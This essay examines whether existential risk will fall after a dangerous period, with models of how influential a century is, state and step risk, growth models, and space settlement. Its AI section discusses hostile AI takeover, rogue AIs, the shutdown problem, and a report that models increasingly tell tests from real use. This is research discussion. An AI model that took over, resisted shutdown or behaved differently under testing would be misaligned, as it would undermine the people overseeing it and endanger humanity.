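Equal results are unlikely, though. Imagine three centuries with risks of 10%, 40% and 20%, after which humanity is safe. The 10% century has a neglected danger that a little research would mostly fix. In the 40% century, governments are in an arms race that outsiders can't influence much. By the 20% century, the governments have calmed down and people have learned from their mistakes. One unit of resources removes 30% of that century's risk in the first, 2% in the second and 20% in the third.

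| | First century | Second century | Third century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the risk that one unit removes | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Fall in risk | 3 points | 0.8 points | 4 points |
| Chance of surviving the other two centuries | 48% | 72% | 54% |
| Gain, valued from the start | 0.0144 *V_safe* | 0.0058 *V_safe* | 0.0216 *V_safe* |

The second century is the most dangerous but the least influential. A unit of resources does nearly four times as much good in the third century, which has half the risk. To match that, a unit in the second century would have to remove 7.5% of its risk instead of 2%. If one unit removed a tenth of the risk in each century, the gains would be 0.0048, 0.0288 and 0.0108 of *V_safe*, and the second century would be the most influential.

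These gains include the chance that humanity lasts long enough to use the resources. Someone in the first century considering saving for the third has to count that chance, which is 54%. Influence in MacAskill's sense leaves it out, so the gains for people already living in the first, second and third centuries are 0.0144, 0.0064 and 0.04 of *V_safe*. The order is the same, but the third century's lead is larger because its people have no further dangerous centuries to survive.

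This advantage of being last can make influence rise while the danger stays the same. In a dangerous period of ten centuries at 20% risk each, removing a tenth of one century's risk is worth about 2.7*v* to people in the first century and 20*v* to people in the tenth, counting only the value of the safe era. But a donor in the first century has only a 13% chance that anyone will survive to spend the money in the tenth, which exactly cancels the advantage of waiting. Saving would then be better than spending immediately only if the money grew or people became better at reducing risk.

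### Dangers that recur and dangers of a single step

The number of dangerous centuries depends partly on the kind of danger humanity faces. The EA Forum topic page *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing the risks of being in a certain state from the risks of moving to a new one, although some mentions of the distinction predate the book. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the state lasts. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from making a particular change, and the total risk generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes. The page gives artificial intelligence as perhaps the clearest example.

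An estimate of this century's risk doesn't show how long the danger will last. Suppose two people both put the risk this century at one in six and expect it to fall eventually to 0.1% per century. The first expects the danger to end after this century, while the second expects it to last ten centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 17*v* on the first view and 3.3*v* on the second. If both people double their estimates to one in three per dangerous century, the value doubles to 33*v* on the first view but falls to about 1*v* on the second.

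The distinction also affects which actions are worth taking. If a state with a risk of 20% per century would last ten centuries, ending it one century sooner raises the chance of reaching safety from 10.7% to 13.4%. If the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, that gain is worth about 27*v*, nearly ten times as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk. Hurrying through a step has no such benefit, and whether to take it quickly or slowly depends on the particular danger.

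The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work this out for technology. They start with a state risk, in which the chance of catastrophe at any moment depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the area under the curve of this chance over time, and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). If humanity moves through a range of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level, and that range adds half as much to *X*. If a range of technology would take two centuries to pass through, each with a 20% risk, passing through it in one century would raise the chance of surviving it from 64% to 80%.

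Halting technological development leads to catastrophe in the long run, because any constant risk above zero adds to *X* without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The risk might be much lower there than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and new biological dangers again, and if this happened often enough, one repeat would presumably end in catastrophe. In one of their examples, the risk starts at 0.1% a year, and skipping ten years of technological development raises the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

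For transition risk, they make the chance of catastrophe depend on how fast technology is advancing. Speed raises cumulative risk if running two risky experiments together is more dangerous than running them one after the other, lowers it if running them together is less dangerous, and makes no difference if the danger is the same. If all the risk comes from new advances, stopping altogether is safest. In a later version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stopping still leaves some risk if dangerous technology already exists, and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

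The results for state risk apply to speeding up all technology evenly. In practice, people can often speed up vaccines while slowing the technology for engineering pathogens, and the 2024 version grants that this may well lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the pace of everything. The argument for speed also gives no reason to think that the risk will eventually fall, and if it won't, moving faster along the same path doesn't help.

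People can face both kinds of risk at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. Surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but many healthier years follow if it succeeds. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die of the disease while waiting.

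Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder of when to stop waiting and take the step. The best time is when the proportional rate at which the step is getting safer has fallen to the level of the background risk. For example, if the background risk is 0.2% a year and humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving the step today, waiting another year is worthwhile when it raises that chance by more than 0.16 percentage points. A high background risk is therefore a reason to accept a more dangerous step, even if nobody can lower the background risk.

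The EA Forum page argues that most existential risk comes from steps, because humans cause most of it and human-made risks tend to be step risks, while natural ones tend to be state risks. The claim about human-made risks is doubtful. Inventing nuclear weapons was a step, but most of the danger has come from the eighty years since, during which governments have kept them ready for use, and it could continue for as long as the weapons exist. Other new technologies may also be dangerous both when they arrive and for as long as people have them.

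The classification also depends on the length of time someone has in mind. For example, two centuries of nuclear danger that end in disarmament are a risk that recurs every year for the people living through them, but a single risky step before a safe future for someone considering the next hundred thousand years. The value of acting depends on how much danger is left after the part that people can now reduce.

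### When the danger comes back

A safe era may also end. Muñoz Morán calls a period of unusually high extinction risk a "great filter", a term from the economist Robin Hanson. He treats the time of perils as the case with only one filter. Artificial intelligence might be the first filter, and a dying sun or hostile aliens might be a later one. In an example with two filters, a dangerous century is followed by 500 safer years, another dangerous century, and then a long safe era.

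A temporary cut in today's risk is worth less if a second dangerous period follows, because humanity could survive the first period and still die out in the second. Muñoz Morán's text puts this loss of value at about 25%, but the table of results gives about 18% when every year is valued equally.

| How long a 0.01% cut lasts | One dangerous period | Two dangerous periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
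| 1 year | 15.5 hours | 12.8 hours | −18% |
| 5 years | 3.2 days | 2.7 days | −18% |
| 500 years | 76 days | 62 days | −18% |
| 2,000 years | 114 days | 140 days | +22% |

The values are again expressed as amounts of time in today's world. The text may have reversed the comparison, since short-lived cuts in risk are about 22% more valuable with one dangerous period than with two. If the value of each year grows, the table shows a fall of about 19%. Either way, the effect is small compared with that of the danger never ending.

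The fall in value is about what one would expect if humanity had roughly a four-in-five chance of surviving the second dangerous period, because most of the future's value comes after it. A cut in risk that lasts 2,000 years becomes more valuable because it lasts long enough to make both dangerous periods safer. This benefit outweighs the lower chance of reaching the final safe era.

A second dangerous period can also be more influential than the first without being more dangerous. Suppose each lasts one century and carries a 20% risk, with five centuries at 0.1% each between them and the same low risk after the second. Removing a tenth of their own century's risk is worth about 16*v* to people in the first dangerous century and 20*v* to people in the second. Extinction in the first would end everything, but the expected value of the future it would destroy is lower because that future still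 includes the second period's risk.

Repeated danger reduces the value of the future far more than a single return of danger does. If one century in every ten carried a 20% risk and the other nine carried 0.1%, the future after each dangerous century would be worth about 47*v* instead of 999*v*. Removing a tenth of the risk in a dangerous century would then be worth about 1*v* instead of 20*v*. This value would be the same in every dangerous century, regardless of how many had come before.

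## Reasons to expect or doubt that risk will fall

People who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. As *High risk, low reward* points out, that reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why. The fall also has to be large. Going from 20% per century to 0.1%, for example, means cutting the risk 200-fold. It has to come before an existential catastrophe occurs, and it has to last. Apart from advanced AI, the usual explanations are that humanity will become wiser, become richer, or spread to other planets.

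### Ord's estimates and how they have changed

Most of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk comes from two dangers. The table gives his best guesses from *The Precipice* for the next hundred years, and the direction in which he thought each risk had moved by his February 2024 talk reviewing them.

| Source of existential risk | Estimate in *The Precipice* | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
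| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | Not reviewed |

AI and pandemics make up about four-fifths of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, so a fall in the other risks would barely change it. *The Precipice Revisited* gives no new numbers, because Ord had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much.

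Ord thinks climate risk is down for two reasons. Countries have cut their emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made the world safer. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Like the radar observations of Apophis, the narrower range lowered the estimated risk without changing the danger itself, so only the cut in emissions is an example of people reducing a danger.

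Nuclear risk, by contrast, rose. Russia invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026 with no further renewal possible, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, stopped funding it. A few years can't establish a trend in a risk that Ord estimates per century, but these years show no sign that a 200-fold fall has begun.

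### Wisdom

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and wrote that if people go on accumulating "only power and not wisdom", they will surely destroy themselves. This shows why wisdom is desirable but gives no reason to expect it. Ord treats humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could grow up and become wiser by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person didn't.

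Thorstad thinks this lacks detail, and tries to estimate how much particular virtues could achieve. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, its leaders would be responsible for protecting 20 times as many people. Unity could therefore make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to them, which he considers orders of magnitude too little.

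The limit of 20 is too low for most countries. Thorstad writes that many nations have at least 5% of the world's people, but only India and China do. The United States has about 4%, and Russia has less than 2%, so Russia's factor would be more than 50. A bigger problem is that he counts only how many people a government cares about and leaves out the danger that rivalry between governments creates. A single world government would have no rival to aim nuclear weapons at, even if it cared little about future generations. Ord also worries that competition leads AI companies to neglect safety. Unity could reduce dangers like these much more than a factor of 20 suggests, though it would help less against a small group that engineers a virus.

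Several virtues together could also reduce risk more than any one of them alone. If unity cut the risk 20-fold and patience cut it another 20-fold, a risk of 20% per century would fall to 0.05%. Thorstad accepts that some combination might be enough, but says nobody has shown that it would be. He is especially doubtful about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

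Covid tested Ord's claim in *The Precipice* that humanity could unite against a clear and present danger. In 2024 he reported that the unity had lasted a few months before people divided along national and political lines, and that British and American spending on defences against the next pandemic had been disappointing. He had also expected more of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. One possible explanation he had heard was that both had once been able to manage such a crisis, but lost the skill over decades of not needing it. This would be a serious problem for any institution meant to keep existential risk low for centuries, because it would get less practice if it worked well.

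Ord is more hopeful about technologies that require little of people. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could stop it from spreading indoors. These technologies would work against engineered diseases as well as natural ones, and because clean air also prevents colds and flu, people would have a reason to keep paying for it. They could lower the risk even if humanity became no wiser. Ord also thinks that norms and institutions for keeping existential risk low could make substantial progress within decades. That would be soon enough, but he doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall.

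### Wealth

The economic argument is that it makes sense for people to spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer, even if they become no wiser, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if they die. Economists have suggested that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once the country is rich enough to care more about clean air than about further growth, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he wrote alone in 2020. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the result as a "pivot to safety".

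In this model, people work either on consumption goods or on safety, and in both areas they can do research that makes later work more productive. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

*δ* = *δ̄* × *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*

where *C* is the output of consumption goods, *H* is the output of safety goods, and *δ̄* is a constant that sets the overall level. The exponents *ε* and *β* determine how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it. For example, if *ε* is 1.2 and *β* is 1, doubling both outputs raises the risk by 15%. Doubling consumption while quadrupling safety lowers it by 43%.

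Aschenbrenner proves that if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, and *ε* isn't much larger than *β*, the best policy moves workers into safety work fast enough to drive the risk towards zero. The risk may rise for several centuries first, but humanity still has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. If *ε* is much larger than *β*, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

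Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts the equation. Consumption drives climate change, but the larger risks on Ord's list come from AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Even if an idea does no damage until someone uses it, a laboratory can make a dangerous virus without adding noticeably to the world's consumption. Thorstad also doubts that moving workers into safety work always reduces risk, since some protective technologies, such as asteroid deflection, may be dangerous themselves. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of the model, calls the equation a vast simplification and the conclusions "not very robust". A contributor to the discussion under Thorstad's forum post suspected that the result depends mainly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially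 and quickly.

### The revised model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the equation in 2024. In the new version,

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky way of producing something or by paying to detect pandemics. Technology now raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft.

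It answers his point about consumption, but not his doubt about buying safety. The model requires *β* to be larger than *α*, so people can always lower the risk by keeping their consumption fixed and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, *x* halves and so does the risk. This option may not exist if some dangers don't respond to spending, or if the only known defence is also dangerous.

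The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. The best policy balances the benefit of consuming slightly more against the harm from the added risk. When *γ* is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of survival levels off, so people accept less and less risk. Humanity then has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. When *γ* is exactly 1, the risk still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that put *γ* above 1.

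Their planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future for risk to fall. In their simulation, risk eventually falls even though the planner discounts future well-being by 2% a year. Growing wealth therefore brings about some of the reduction in risk that Ord hopes will come from patience. The 2025 version adds that technology may also remove dangers directly, without anyone giving up consumption.

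### How fast wealth could lower the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their simulation that technology grows by 2% a year, that *γ* is 1.5 and that the present risk is about 0.1% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, and they choose the other numbers to make the risk begin to fall about a century later, so that date is an assumption, not a forecast. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today onward, of never causing its own destruction.

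Solving their equations with the same numbers gives a slow fall in risk, from about 14% over the next hundred years to 9% over the following hundred and 6% over the hundred after that. The risk would take about 1,250 years to reach 0.1% per century, and by then technology would allow people to consume roughly 80 billion times as much as they can today. If growth stopped at 1,000 times today's level, the risk would stay at about 4% per century, and humanity could expect to survive only about 25 more centuries.

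The risk would fall faster with a higher *γ*. With a *γ* of 2, it would eventually fall by about 0.67% a year instead of 0.4%. But growth would still have to continue for a very long time, and Thorstad has good reasons to doubt that exponential growth can. The wealth argument makes it plausible that risk would fall somewhat, but doesn't establish that it would fall far enough.

If growth did continue, a slow fall in risk would be enough to make the present century influential. In the simulation, removing a tenth of the risk over the next hundred years raises humanity's chance of lasting survival by about one percentage point. A long dangerous period reduces this gain less than it does in Thorstad's model, because the simulation's later centuries are much safer than its earlier ones, while the risk in Thorstad's model stays at 20% until the period ends.

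### When societies spend too little on safety

All of these results assume that someone chooses the best policy for the whole world. Thorstad replies that safety is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Each country would prefer others to pay, and future people, who have the most to gain, can't vote. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives similar reasons for expecting both markets and governments to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, mainly criticizes the 2020 model for treating policy as one collective decision about how much danger to accept in return for consumption.

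The simulation requires a great deal of such policy. A hundred years from now, people would be giving up about 60% of what they could consume, although they would still consume nearly three times as much as today. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or about a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice because it leaves out costs such as those of regulation. Low spending now is also consistent with their simulation, in which the best policy is to give up nothing until the risk peaks. They recognise that this feature is unappealing, and show that a small change to the equation removes it.

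A rough calculation with the same equations shows how much bad policy could matter. Suppose policymakers counted only a twentieth of the value of survival, roughly as a country with 5% of the world's people might if it had to pay for measures that protect everyone. Annual risk would then peak at 1.6% in about 2160, instead of at 0.18% in about 2049, and humanity's chance of lasting survival would drop from 65% to about 2%.

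The exact figures depend on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative numbers, but a difference this large is a problem for Thorstad's argument about unity. A factor of 20 looks too small for unity to end the danger on its own, but if growing wealth is already lowering the risk in the long run, the same factor could make the difference between probable survival and near-certain extinction. Thorstad considers wisdom and wealth separately, and each looks weaker alone than the two do together.

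Growth without a policy response could increase existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Humanity may survive if progress is slow enough, but faster progress makes catastrophe certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk that Aschenbrenner predicts.

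### Space settlement

Sagan and Parfit both expected humanity to become safer once it had settled other planets. Settling other planets works well against disasters that strike one place at a time. If each of ten settlements had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten that century would be about one in ten million. But more settlements don't help against a danger that could destroy all of them at once. If the chance of such a disaster is 5% per century, humanity's extinction risk stays at 5% or more, however many planets it lives on.

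Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, so settling other planets would almost eliminate the natural risks. On Ord's figures, that would lower the total existential risk this century from 16.67% to 16.66%. Removing all the risk from climate change and nuclear war as well would only bring it down to about 16.5%.

Engineered diseases and hostile AI are harder to escape by settling other planets. Thorstad doubts that a machine that had taken control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to Mars. He accepts that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a threat from another star. But reaching that point would take many millennia, and at a risk of one in six per century, humanity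 would have less than a 3% chance of surviving two millennia.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humanity would still have a long future even if only a few settlements survived. Distance would make war between planets difficult and mostly pointless, since states that hardly interact have little to fight about. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that distance won't stop every threat, because a hostile AI that affects one planet will probably affect them all. Rendall answers that a dangerous message does harm only if someone receives it. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape existential risk, and they might cut off all communication. With ten settlements inside the Solar System, there is a reasonable chance that at least some would do this.

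A commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* objected that a hostile AI wouldn't need anyone to receive a message, because it could send a weapon. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be much easier to destroy than life on Earth. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits on distant planets. The commenter replied that it would need the same motives to kill isolated islanders on Earth. If it wanted to turn all available matter into computers, for example, it would have a reason to do both. This reply is strong because anyone who expects a hostile AI to kill everyone on Earth has already assumed such a motive. Rendall's argument works better if the AI would kill only the people who got in its way, but then some people on Earth might survive too.

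Rendall also suggests that some settlements might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and still survive for a long time. Another commenter doubted that anyone could live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. That seems right for every other known planet, so settlements without modern technology, though best protected from its dangers, might be the least able to survive. A third commenter defended a more modest benefit, which is that a settlement could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic on Earth and then send people back, even if it wasn't fully independent.

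Spreading out could add to the danger, because with more civilisations there are more chances for one to build something that destroys all the others. If each of 1,000 civilisations had a one in 100,000 chance per century of doing so, the total risk would be about 1% per century. One commenter therefore suggested that humanity should stay in the Solar System until it has worked out how to govern a galaxy. Rendall replied that most scholars who study the balance between attack and defence think it tends to favour defence, and that attacking across interstellar distances should be harder still. Neither point applies to vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

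Space settlement could help keep existential risk low once it is low, but it is unlikely to reduce a high risk soon. The settlements that humanity could build within a few centuries would be close to the Earth and probably dependent on it. Settlements far enough away to be safe would come much later, and humanity would need other ways to survive until then.

Rendall doesn't claim that settlement alone will be enough. In a follow-up post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, whether that is space settlement, a benign superintelligence or a development nobody has foreseen. When a commenter asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called his estimate a subjective judgement but said he was fairly confident 0.5% was too low.

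## Whether advanced AI would end the dangerous period

Wisdom, wealth and space settlement all seem too slow or too uncertain to make humanity safe soon. Many people who think this century is both dangerous and influential rely on artificial intelligence instead. They think most of the risk comes from AI that pursues goals its makers never wanted. They also think advanced AI that does what people want would protect humanity from this and all other dangers for a very long time.

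Thorstad doesn't assess this argument. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he mentions that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the questions are too difficult to address in one paper. His criticisms therefore don't address the route to safety that many of his opponents find most convincing.

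### Bernard's four claims

David Bernard, in *Charting the precipice* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, divides the argument into four claims:

- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
- Aligned AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals match people's own, will bring existential risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
- Reducing the risk will lead to a very long, very large and good future.
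- Morality gives that future so much weight that securing it matters far more than anything else people could do.

Bernard then splits these claims into 18 premises, some on remote matters such as whether humanity will meet aliens. Five bear directly on how far people can lower the risk and how long it would stay low: that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, that aligned AI could deal with the other existential risks, that it could also hold off misaligned AI, that it would stay aligned indefinitely, and that there are no unknown dangers.

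The claim about a good future also needs more care when the catastrophe is an AI takeover. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Preventing the takeover would then gain the difference between *V_safe* and the value of that AI civilisation. If the AI civilisation were worth half as much as a human one, the gain would be half of *V_safe*. MacAskill expects most readers to think the AI civilisation would be worse, but they do have to make that judgement.

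### How hard AI is to control

Bernard notes that if aligned AI were easy to build, there would be no need to worry about misaligned AI. The argument therefore depends on alignment being hard. It also depends on extra work making a difference, and extra work achieves very little if advanced AI is almost impossible to control.

The log-odds model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The risk levels in the table are invented.

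| How hard AI is to control | Risk from AI | Fall in risk per small unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1% | 0.0099*k* |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 0.21*k* |
| Very hard | 99% | 0.0099*k* |

Someone who thinks all three equally likely would put the risk from AI at about 43%, and should expect a unit of effort to lower it by 0.077*k*. More than nine-tenths of that reduction comes from the possibility that control is moderately hard. If discouraging research then led this person to raise the chance of "very hard" to a half and lower the chance of "moderately hard" to a sixth, their estimate of the risk this century would rise to about 55%, but the expected effect of a unit of effort would fall by more than two-fifths.

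This applies to work on controlling AI. If control is nearly impossible, people might still lower the risk by not building the most dangerous systems, and Bernard mentions that governments could restrict them by law. If control is very easy, some danger remains, because an AI that faithfully carries out its owner's intentions would carry out those of a terrorist or a would-be dictator too.

People disagree about which row of the table is closest to the truth. John Wentworth estimated in 2020 that AI had about a 10% chance of turning out aligned if developers carried on as they were. In 2023, Bernard took language models' sensible handling of vague instructions as a sign that alignment might be easier than expected. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines a well-known reason for pessimism, the difficulty of building an AI that people can reliably switch off, and suggests that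 a clearer account of the problem may weaken the traditional arguments for existential risk.

The evidence from existing systems is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was produced by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It found that current techniques make failures less common, but not rare enough for high-stakes uses, and that no combination of methods eliminates them. It also concluded that systems then lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. This part of the assessment is already out of date, because AI has become considerably more capable since. Models were also getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

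These findings fit "moderately hard" best, since safety work has an effect but leaves a lot undone. They don't show that the same will be true of AI powerful enough to end the time of perils, or how far another million dollars would lower existential risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing the risk of losing control as a research topic, which suggests that nobody has a settled way of measuring that risk. AI researchers have no equivalent of astronomers' estimates of how many large asteroids are left to find.

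### Whether aligned AI could remove the other dangers

Solving the alignment problem would not by itself make humanity safe for long. On Ord's estimates, eliminating AI risk would still leave an existential risk of about 7.4% this century from everything else. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity could expect to survive only between 12 and 13 more centuries. Aligned AI would also have to reduce the other risks by a very large factor.

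Bernard doubts that advanced AI could eliminate all existential risks. AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption or reduce its effects without being able to prevent it. War between great powers could be even harder to prevent, and AI might make it more likely by speeding up arms races. If engineering a deadly disease turns out to be easier than defending against one, AI would have to stop people from engineering one, which might take more surveillance than they would accept. Developers may also have to make AI less capable to make it safe, which would leave it less able to help with other risks.

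Carl Shulman is much more optimistic. In a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, he gives seven reasons to expect the risk of extinction to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. For instance, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop diseases, and advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. Small local supply chains could regrow after a disaster. AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a robust state.

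Another commenter asked why aligned AI should be able to defeat misaligned AI more than 99.9% of the time, and thought the risk from misaligned AI alone could be 1–5% per century. The answer was that a rogue AI is dangerous today because so much of the Solar System's matter and energy is unused, so it could use them to multiply. Once aligned AIs were using those resources, there could be trillions of them for every living person, and a single new rogue AI would be too heavily outnumbered to win. A reply in the same discussion put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century.

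The size of that disagreement becomes clear if we suppose that this century has a 20% risk and is the only dangerous one.

| Later risk per century | Expected length of the era that follows | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 centuries | 0.4*v* |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 2*v* |
| One in a million | about a million centuries | 20,000*v* |

Meeting the standard in the last row would require defeating far more than 99.9% of attacks. If ten serious attacks happened each century and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying civilisation, the risk would be about 1% per century. With fifty attacks, it would be about 5%. To reduce the risk from ten attacks to one in a million, each could have only a one-in-ten-million chance of succeeding.

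The argument from numbers gives good reason to think a well-established society of aligned AIs would be hard to overthrow. But it assumes that such a society already exists and that people can trust all of its military equipment. Bernard asks how capable an aligned AI would need to be and how much freedom people might have to give up for its protection, and nobody has good answers to these questions yet.

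### Whether the safety could last

Even a small chance of AI losing its alignment would add up over long periods. For humanity to have a 50% chance of keeping AI's protection for a million years, the chance of losing it would have to average no more than about 1 in 14,000 per century. No human institution has shown reliability close to that.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, makes the best-known argument that AI could end the dangerous period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at intellectual work in general. In MacAskill's summary of their proposal, a single power that dominated the world and wanted to preserve a constitution would build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and make every police and military system obey that AGI. The dominant power would also store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster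 could destroy them all.

Because AI systems change as they learn, the authorities could also reload the original copy from time to time and ask it whether its successors were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Rival countries could use a similar method to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's AI systems were loyal to the treaty.

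MacAskill gives several more reasons why the future may be more stable than the past. Today, rulers die and their successors have different values, but digital minds need not age, and people may be able to design the values of the next generation. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but this would stop at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. Conquest might also stop if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack.

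Safety also wouldn't need to be permanent from the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of failure is 10% in each period, however long the period is, the government has a 35% chance of still holding power after ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years. If the chance of failure also halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. With a 10% chance of failure every ten years, it would almost certainly fail within a few centuries.

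These mechanisms make lasting safety possible, but not necessarily likely. A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a shorter presentation of MacAskill's ideas, objected that the ability to redesign oneself and one's descendants should make society less stable. The technology seems able to make society either more or less stable, depending on whether the people in charge want to preserve their values or experiment with them. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

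The same methods could preserve a dictatorship. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Ord would count a permanent regime of that kind as an existential catastrophe, so stability reduces existential risk only if the society it preserves is worth having.

### A series of new dangers

Aligned AI might instead bring one new danger after another. *ASI existential risk* (Michael Nielsen, 2025) argues that the main problem with artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task, is the deep understanding of nature it would bring, rather than the chance that it escapes control. Such understanding can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics, for instance, helped to produce modern electronics and medicine, but also nuclear weapons.

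Nielsen thinks superintelligence could quickly uncover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Without AI, people might take centuries to find them, or never find them. AI would also reduce the skill and money needed to use them. Making one system refuse to help wouldn't solve the problem, because many governments, companies and individuals would have their own systems and would disagree about what those should refuse to do. Nielsen doesn't claim to know whether any recipe for ruin exists, and nobody else knows either.

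He takes seriously the reply that societies usually deal with the dangers of new technology as they arise, and would have AI to help them. Governments did this with the ozone hole. But this works only if problems grow slowly enough for institutions to catch up, which they don't always do. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

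Nielsen and Shulman are mostly describing different stages, so both could be right. Nielsen worries about a world where powerful AI is spreading among many rivals, while Shulman's protections belong to a world where aligned AI already enforces the rules. Getting from the first world to the second would depend on having the protections in place before the dangerous knowledge has spread.

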